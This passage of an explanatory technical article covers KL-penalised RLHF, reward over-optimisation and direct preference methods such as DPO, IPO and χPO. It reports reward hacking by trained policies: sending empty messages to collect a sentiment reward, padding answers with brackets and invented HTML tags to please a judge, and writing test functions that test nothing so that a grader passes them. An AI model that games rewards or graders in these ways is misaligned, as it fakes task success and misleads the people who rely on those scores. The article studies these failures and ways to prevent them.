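If the tail is heavy, the divergence from the reference model approaches zero as the threshold $t$ rises, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence stays near $c$.

A single answer is enough to see the effect. Suppose the reference model gives some string of text a probability of $10^{-12}$, the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of one million, and every other answer scores 0. A policy raises its probability to $10^{-3}$ and shrinks all the others in proportion:

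$$\mathrm{KL} = 10^{-3}\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02$$

The average proxy reward rises by 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.02 nats. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2. The other 99.9% of answers are as good as before, so the 1,000-point increase doesn't benefit people.

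Raising β hardly helps. By the formula for the penalised optimum, β would have to be about 48,000 to limit this string to one answer in a thousand, and at 36,000 the string would still make up half of all answers. With a truly heavy-tailed reward, the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite for every β, so the soft value is infinite and there is no optimum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Training would have to sample about a trillion answers to produce this string once. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary penalised training.

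They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored about 1.9 above Llama's average, but it was so unlikely that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and both reward models are fairly small.

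If the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality provably grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which factors into a part for quality and a part for error. When quality and error are independent, the error part doesn't affect the distribution of quality under the optimal policy, so the policy improves just as it would with a perfect reward.

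That leaves the over-optimisation of 2022 unexplained, since light tails and independence together would have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. Features that earn an answer an undeserved score, such as padding or flattery, may also make it worse. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, when they vary most among mediocre answers, the very highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors. In the toy hack, error also depends on quality, because the proxy's only error is on C, which is worthless.

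### A reference model that only predicts

The guarantee about rare behaviour protects people only if the reference model gives unwanted behaviour a low enough probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a reference model trained to predict human text often won't. Even if people never do a certain thing, a limited sample of their behaviour can't rule it out, so a careful predictor gives it some probability.

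A policy can be close to a reference model that imitates people well without being close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The people's divergence from the reference model is only 0.001 nats, so by the usual measure the model is excellent. A policy identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it and takes the action once in a thousand times. That policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

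The main theorem applies this to an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both fit past data equally well, so if describing the switch takes 100 extra bits, the longer hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-100}$ of the shorter one's weight. Making the switch therefore adds at most about 69 nats in total to a policy's KL divergence from the predictor, however long the policy then runs.

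That is 0.007 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. More training data barely helps. It affects the bound only by making the events that remain unprecedented harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This result depends on several assumptions. No computer can run the idealised predictor, and it is unclear how closely a neural network resembles it. The theorem is again about which policies exist, and it takes a further premise, drawn from other work, to conclude that nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour. The policy also incurs the KL penalty for the switch only once because it acts in one long episode. In ordinary RLHF every answer is its own episode, so the policy would incur the penalty again in each one, and at β = 0.1 a 69-nat switch would reduce the reward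 by 6.9 points per answer. The argument is therefore more worrying for agents that act over long periods than for chatbots that write short replies.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, the team trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. A small classifier scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and that score was the reward. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because either the reward outweighed it or the policy learned nothing. So the team built a network that could not exceed a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

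With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reliable reward of 0.5 each. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained some silence, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing added almost no divergence. Longer conversations under the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty messages, even though the divergence per token was smaller. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher over the 20-nat policy's teacher 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat policy's teacher 85% of the time.

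The experiment supports part of the argument. A policy with a modest KL budget did push a predictor into a simple, unhelpful pattern, and continuing the pattern then required little additional KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. They also guess, without counting, that human teachers would fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. If the rate were one in 22,000, a KL budget of 10 nats would be enough for a policy to do it in every conversation.

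One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference model. It would keep a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Those probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, limiting divergence from this model is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model at a useful scale.

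### The penalty against other remedies

Experiments from 2026 compare the penalty with methods that don't limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. One of these methods, gradient regularisation, is based on the idea that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change to the policy loses most of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training towards flatter regions.

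Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes were trained on three kinds of proxy. The first was a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, and GPT-4.1-Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. The second was a language-model judge that saw the correct solutions to school mathematics problems and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The third was a program that checked the final answer and its format on the same problems. The figures are win rates for the first proxy and true accuracy for the other two, in per cent.

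| Proxy reward and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Programmed check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
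| Programmed check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The 1.5B model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% when it was trained with the judge and no KL penalty. In the 0.5B runs, policies filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the programmed check, where there was less to exploit, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and did not improve the larger one's. That fits the practice of turning the penalty off for checkable tasks.

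The reward-model rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that a penalty only stops training early. All of those runs already used early stopping, and the penalised ones still scored 4 to 9 points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the regularised methods, because the team searched for the best strength of each regulariser, which gave those methods more attempts. Even so, the earlier equivalence doesn't seem to hold in general.

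Gradient regularisation ranked first in every row, but its theory assumes continuous actions, a normally distributed policy and a smooth true reward, and none of these assumptions quite fits a language model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could favour a hack that lies on a flat part of the proxy.

Another approach is to correct the reward during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) has a language model periodically read samples of the policy's answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while the penalties let training run longer and end with better results. *Information-Theoretic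 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still limits the policy's distance from the reference model, but measures that distance in the reward model's internal representation of an answer, aiming to leave the policy freer than a token-by-token penalty would.

### Tasks with a checker

A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail can't produce a heavy-tailed reward, but it can still accept wrong answers. Correct answers and exploits that pass get the same reward, so the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities in the reference model by the same factor. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and exploits the checker 2% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimum has 39% correct answers and 4% exploits. With β = 0.25, it has 85% and 8.5%, and the ratio is still ten to one. A stronger penalty therefore reduces exploits only by reducing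 correct answers in the same proportion.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as its baseline. At the optimum, the reference model alone determines what share of passing answers are exploits, and that share can be high on hard problems. If the reference model finds the solution once in 10,000 tries and an exploit once in 100, then 99% of passing answers will be exploits at every β.

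Actual training departs from the baseline because all prompts share one set of parameters. Li and colleagues trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem. At the start, about 13% of passing answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the checker penalised that answer on every other problem. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all problems, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half ended below 13%. With triple the learning rate, the share in that condition rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. These runs maximised only the checker's reward. Without a penalty, every mixture of passing answers earns the same reward, so the policy's final mixture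 depends on the details of training.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on a larger model, using a grader with a more realistic flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The grader ran a test function supplied by the model, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. Besides the usual KL penalty, they tried inoculation prompting, which trains the model under a system prompt containing a request to hack, so that the model associates hacking with that request. They also tried their own method, persona-preserving regularisation, which is another KL penalty against the starting model. It has the same weight of 0.05 but measures the divergence on answers written without the system prompt used in training.

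| | Accuracy (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| Usual KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The usual penalty eliminated hacking, which agrees with the formula, since the starting model almost never used this exploit. It also lost much of the improvement in accuracy. The figures in the table are for the system prompt used in training, where the unpenalised accuracy varied by 6 points between runs, but the pattern also held on average across four system prompts. Average accuracy was 39.5% before training, 40.3% with the usual penalty and about 44% both with no penalty and with the persona-preserving one. The persona-preserving penalty, which measures the distance in a different place, still protected against hacking and avoided most of the loss in accuracy.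 Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit elsewhere makes the model less likely to try it in training, so the reward has fewer chances to reinforce it.

If exploits come from the starting model, developers can also remove them there. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to hack from its supervised fine-tuning data. Deleting the hacking examples and repeating the fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the true reward converged to about 0.78. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a detector caught a hack also preserved real performance. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training task, increasing that deduction cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15%. Both remedies need a way to recognise a hack, but filtering the data needs it only once, before reinforcement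 learning begins.

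## How do direct preference methods turn the log ratio into the reward?

In standard RLHF, developers fit a reward model to preference pairs and then train a policy against it with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single loss. It scores an answer by β times the policy's log ratio, and training adjusts the policy so that these scores predict people's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Several later methods also score answers by the log ratio but use a different loss.

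### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual name for the assumption behind reward-model training that the gap between two rewards is the log odds of a person's choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the toy case, C's reward is one point above B's, so people choose C over B 73% of the time.

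At the KL-penalised optimum, the reward of an answer equals its implicit reward plus the soft value of the prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$. We can substitute that sum for both rewards. The two answers share a prompt, so they share a soft value, and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

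At β = 1, the optimum's log ratios for B and C are 0.23 and 1.23. Their difference is 1, which gives the same 73%. If $Z$ didn't cancel, the method would be impractical, because computing $Z$ means summing over every possible answer.

Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so DPO puts the policy in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

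$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every log ratio is initially 0, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

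Writing the reward as a log ratio excludes nothing important, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither people's choices nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be turned into β times a log ratio by adding a constant for each prompt that makes the soft value zero.

Training is then ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, with no sampling from the policy. Ideally, the reference model generated the answers in those pairs. When the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that generated them is unavailable, the paper recommends first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference.

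The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a sentiment task with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so PPO must have stopped well short of it.

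### One update on one pair

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ sets the size of the push. It is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice, so pairs that they already order correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

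Suppose a person prefers C to B in the toy case, and each answer has its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With β = 1, the factor is 0.5 at the start, so one step of size 1 raises C's score by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves A's unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Probability after | 0.634 | 0.192 | 0.174 |
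| Log ratio after | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The margin is now 1, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, and the factor for the next step is 0.27. The policy is still slightly more likely to answer B than C, because the loss compares log ratios and the reference model gave B three times the probability of C. A is the worst answer and does not appear in the pair, but its probability has also risen, because B lost more probability than C gained.

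If the dataset holds many comparisons of B and C, and C wins 73% of them, the gradients from C's wins and losses cancel at a margin of 1, which is the true gap in reward. But real datasets usually contain each pair only once. If C wins that single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training drives B's probability towards zero relative to C's, whatever the value of β.

### How IPO and KTO change the loss

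Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a fixed target. In the form that Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, with β for their penalty weight, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

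At β = 1 the target is 0.5. The policy in the table has a difference of 1, which is above the target, so the next IPO step on this pair would reduce the difference between B and C. At β = 0.1 the target would be 5.

The IPO loss comes from the same KL-penalised objective, but the reward is the probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the reference model. In the toy case, the rewards are 0.39 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.80 for C. They can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference implies only a limited reward, whereas under Bradley-Terry it implies an infinite gap in reward. The reference model in IPO therefore supplies both the denominator of the log ratio and the answers against which others are compared to define the reward.

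*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) as replacing pairwise preferences with a utility taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Each training example is one answer labelled good or bad. The loss subtracts a baseline from the answer's log ratio, multiplies the result by β and passes it through the logistic function. The baseline sets the level that counts as neutral, and is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the same reference model used in the log ratio. The loss falls as a good answer's log ratio rises above the baseline, or as a bad answer's drops below it.

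### Both probabilities can fall while the margin grows

DPO and IPO constrain only the difference between two log ratios. Suppose the toy dataset compares B and C many times and never includes A. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A policy that gives them 0.99, 0.0052 and 0.0048 has the same ratio between B and C, so it has the same DPO loss. Yet it nearly always gives A, the worst answer.

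Training often moves some way in this direction. Several teams noticed that DPO lowers the probability of preferred and rejected answers together. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They reproduced it in runs that each used one prompt and single-token answers, where the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. After brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one pair and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability. They averaged this figure over ten runs with different prompts.

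| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes after a space |

The shift in the last row is harmless, since the probability moved to other spellings of the same word. In the other rows, where the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

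A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves this representation in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with "No". The step raises the score of any token whose vector points along that remainder.

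Even a made-up example with one dimension can show the preferred answer becoming less likely. The tokens lie on a scale of agreement, with Yes at 2, No at −2 and Never at −3, and No is preferred to Never. The position of No minus that of Never is +1, and a step of that size raises the score of Yes by 2 and lowers the scores of No and Never by 2 and 3. If the probabilities began at 5% for Yes, 90% for No and 5% for Never, they become about 75%, 25% and 0.5%. The difference in log ratios between No and Never has grown by 1, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers Yes. The probability of No falls because the answers share a parameter. In the earlier toy update, each answer had its own score, so a step on a single pair always made the preferred answer more likely.

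For longer answers, the similarity of the model's internal representations also matters. Razin and colleagues add up the representations over all positions of the preferred answer to get $h^+$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $h^-$, and define a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

Their theory assumes that representations can be adjusted freely, which is not true in a real network, but its prediction held up. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by this score. The log-probability of preferred answers fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on low-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

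The same team tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from each model, preferred refusals to compliance, and let a reward model choose when both answers were of the same type. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, a similar pair like "No" and "Never". On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out requests were similar. A trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain these drops, because refusing was the only goal.

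Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers also prevented it, but the filtered data raised refusal rates more. DPO therefore needs pairs whose answers really differ, and sampling twice from an already well-trained model often fails to produce them.

Preferred answers can become less probable even when training is improving the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference model has usually had supervised training on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log ratio over a model's own samples is minus the KL divergence from that model to the policy, which is negative whenever the two differ. In the paper's experiments,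 quality first improved as this average fell and then declined. Some fall therefore comes with any useful training, and its size alone doesn't separate good runs from bad ones.

### Why the penalty reaches only the answers in the data

DPO's equivalence to KL-penalised training assumes that preferences determine the log ratio of every answer. In the toy case, they would if the data compared all three answers often enough. The fitted margins would fix the ratios between the probabilities, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, the only possible policy would be the penalised optimum.

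With only B and C in the data, a policy that answers A 99% of the time fits just as well. That policy scores −0.45 under the penalised objective at β = 1, compared with 0.77 for the optimum and 0.50 for the unchanged reference model. Reinforcement learning would reveal the problem because it samples from the policy. As the policy shifted towards A, most samples would be A, each with a low reward and a growing penalty. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss has no term for answers outside the dataset.

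Every policy is the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward, including the bad policy above, whose implicit reward ranks A highest. So this property doesn't show that DPO regularises, though papers sometimes cite it as evidence.

Rafailov and colleagues treat the problem as a regression in which each preference pair is one equation and the log ratio for each possible combination of prompt and answer is an unknown. Language has vastly more such combinations than any dataset has pairs, so the loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which put high probability on answers that are not in the data. They also trained a small recurrent network on a tree of three-step sequences, with three demonstrations and one preference. They used DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss stops increasing the β-scaled margin once it reaches 1. All three methods moved substantial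 probability to sequences outside the data, and the results varied a lot between repeated runs, as one would expect if the loss has many minima.

The starting point, the network's architecture and the optimiser determine which of these minima training reaches. The result can be harmless, since a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model and takes small steps tends to stay near it. But this restrains the policy less strongly than the penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived.

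Hu and colleagues raise a different objection. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any loss of this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor also moves the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. The result covers DPO, IPO and many variants. All of these losses start from a margin of zero on every prompt, and for almost any set of preferences, moving the margin away from zero can lower the loss. However, ordinary KL-penalised training behaves similarly, because its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ on every prompt, however good they already are. The objection therefore applies to the shared objective as much as to the shortcut. Hu and colleagues accordingly propose losses that do not use an implicit reward, and report higher win rates than for DPO-based models.

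### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

The 2023 DPO paper reported a slight decline in quality late in one training run and mentioned over-optimisation as a possible cause. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran experiments that suggest it was the cause. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

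For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. At small values of β, which allow large divergences, the win rate peaked after about 25% of one pass through the data, then declined while the divergence kept growing. The usual explanation of overfitting, that a model memorises repeated examples, does not explain a decline this early, because the policy had not yet been trained on most of the pairs even once.

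The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the larger 6.9B model over-optimised less. IPO ended at lower divergences than DPO and SLiC for the same β, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline. Its fixed target may explain this, although β means something slightly different in each loss.

The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning against a reward model also fitted these results, with win rates in place of gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the form of the curve for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. So the fit confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't show that direct methods follow the reinforcement-learning curve in particular.

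The training loss had little relation to the win rate, so a developer can't use it to find the peak. Length accounts for part of the exploitation. An answer's length predicted much more of its log ratio in the smaller models than in the larger ones, which suggests that a weak model learns the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Correcting for length changed where the decline began but did not remove it. The team saw similar curves with a Gemma 2 model on a dialogue dataset. All of these models are small by current standards, and the judge was a language model, so the exact position of the peak may not carry over to larger systems.

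### A chi-squared penalty

Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset could mean that the data lack the necessary information, or that the algorithm uses them badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the second explanation and blame the KL divergence for penalising large departures too weakly. They add the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

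KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's answers, while chi-squared divergence grows with the average of the ratio. The difference is very large for answers that are rare under the reference model. The string from the previous section has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ and a mistaken reward of one million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only 0.02 nats of KL divergence, but about 500,000 of chi-squared divergence. With β = 1, the new penalty would limit the string to about one answer in a million.

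The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, χPO has

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and it also clips the margin to a fixed range. The logarithm has to stay, because a chi-squared penalty alone can make the best policy give some answers zero probability, and then nobody can read the reward back from the policy. In the toy update above, the ratios became 1.74 for C and 0.64 for B. DPO's margin was 1.0, but the extra term makes it 2.1 under χPO, so the factor for the next step would be 0.11 rather than 0.27. The policy has to move less to account for the same preference.

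The case for this particular divergence rests on how errors spread. A reward fitted to the reference model's answers is accurate on average for answers of that kind. To see how much worse it can be on another policy's answers, define the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

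The average error under the policy is at most about $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times the typical error under the reference model. In the toy case, $C^\pi$ is 1.8 for the β = 1 optimum and 10 for a policy that always answers C. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence therefore grows with the uncertainty of the policy's own reward estimate.

From this Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee. With a suitable β and high probability, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any comparison policy $\pi'$ in true average reward by at most a constant multiple of

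$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $R$ the largest possible reward, $V$ a bound on differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The important term is the coefficient $C^{\pi'}$. With enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model covers, and it is never much worse than the reference model, whose coefficient is 1. The corresponding results for DPO contain the largest coefficient of any policy under consideration. If one of those policies always gives an answer with reference probability $10^{-12}$, its coefficient is $10^{12}$.

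Their worked example shows how the two methods diverge when some answers are missing from the data. The reference model gives a safe answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, as does the remaining answer. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.05 DPO gives that wrong answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer over 99%. Raising β to 0.15 makes DPO give the safe answer 94% of the time in this simple version, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder one in which no β works well. DPO with an added supervised term also fails there, even though that term helped in the refusal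 experiment.

The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and the policies under consideration include the optimum. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, so the bound is far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. The best β depends on quantities that nobody can observe, and a β chosen without them gives a weaker bound. If preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind, however large the dataset.

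In preliminary experiments, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o judged the result at the end of each run. The figures are percentage win rates, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
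| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much harder to ruin with a bad setting. But the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds the chi-squared term to the KL term, so comparing rows at equal β favours it. At the best setting for each method the gap is 0.7 points, within the noise. DPO also peaked at about half a pass, and the table gives it no credit for stopping there. Nor is χPO immune, since its own win rate fell by 8 points between two passes and four at β = 0.05. On this evidence it mainly saves tuning, which has some value when nobody can measure true quality during training.

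Later work has extended the method and found a weakness. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to preference data with privacy protection or corrupted labels. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests what happens when a model other than the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. In a controlled problem with three answers, χPO chose a suboptimal one. χPO treats a reward estimate as more reliable when the reference model gives that answer more often, so it relied on the estimate for a common answer and discounted the correct, high estimate for the best answer. DPO failed on the same problem for its usual reason, that the data did not cover every policy. PEPO, a new method from the same paper, worked without information about where the data came from. The mismatch is common because developers often train on public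 preference datasets with answers written by other models.

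## How well does the log ratio judge answers?

DPO trains a policy to write answers, but the policy's log ratios also give every answer a score, called the implicit reward. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of several samples, or to label new preference pairs for another round of training. An explicit reward model does the same job, and can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. But it computes the score by multiplying the network's internal representation of the whole answer by a learned set of weights, while the implicit reward adds up the log ratios of the answer's tokens.

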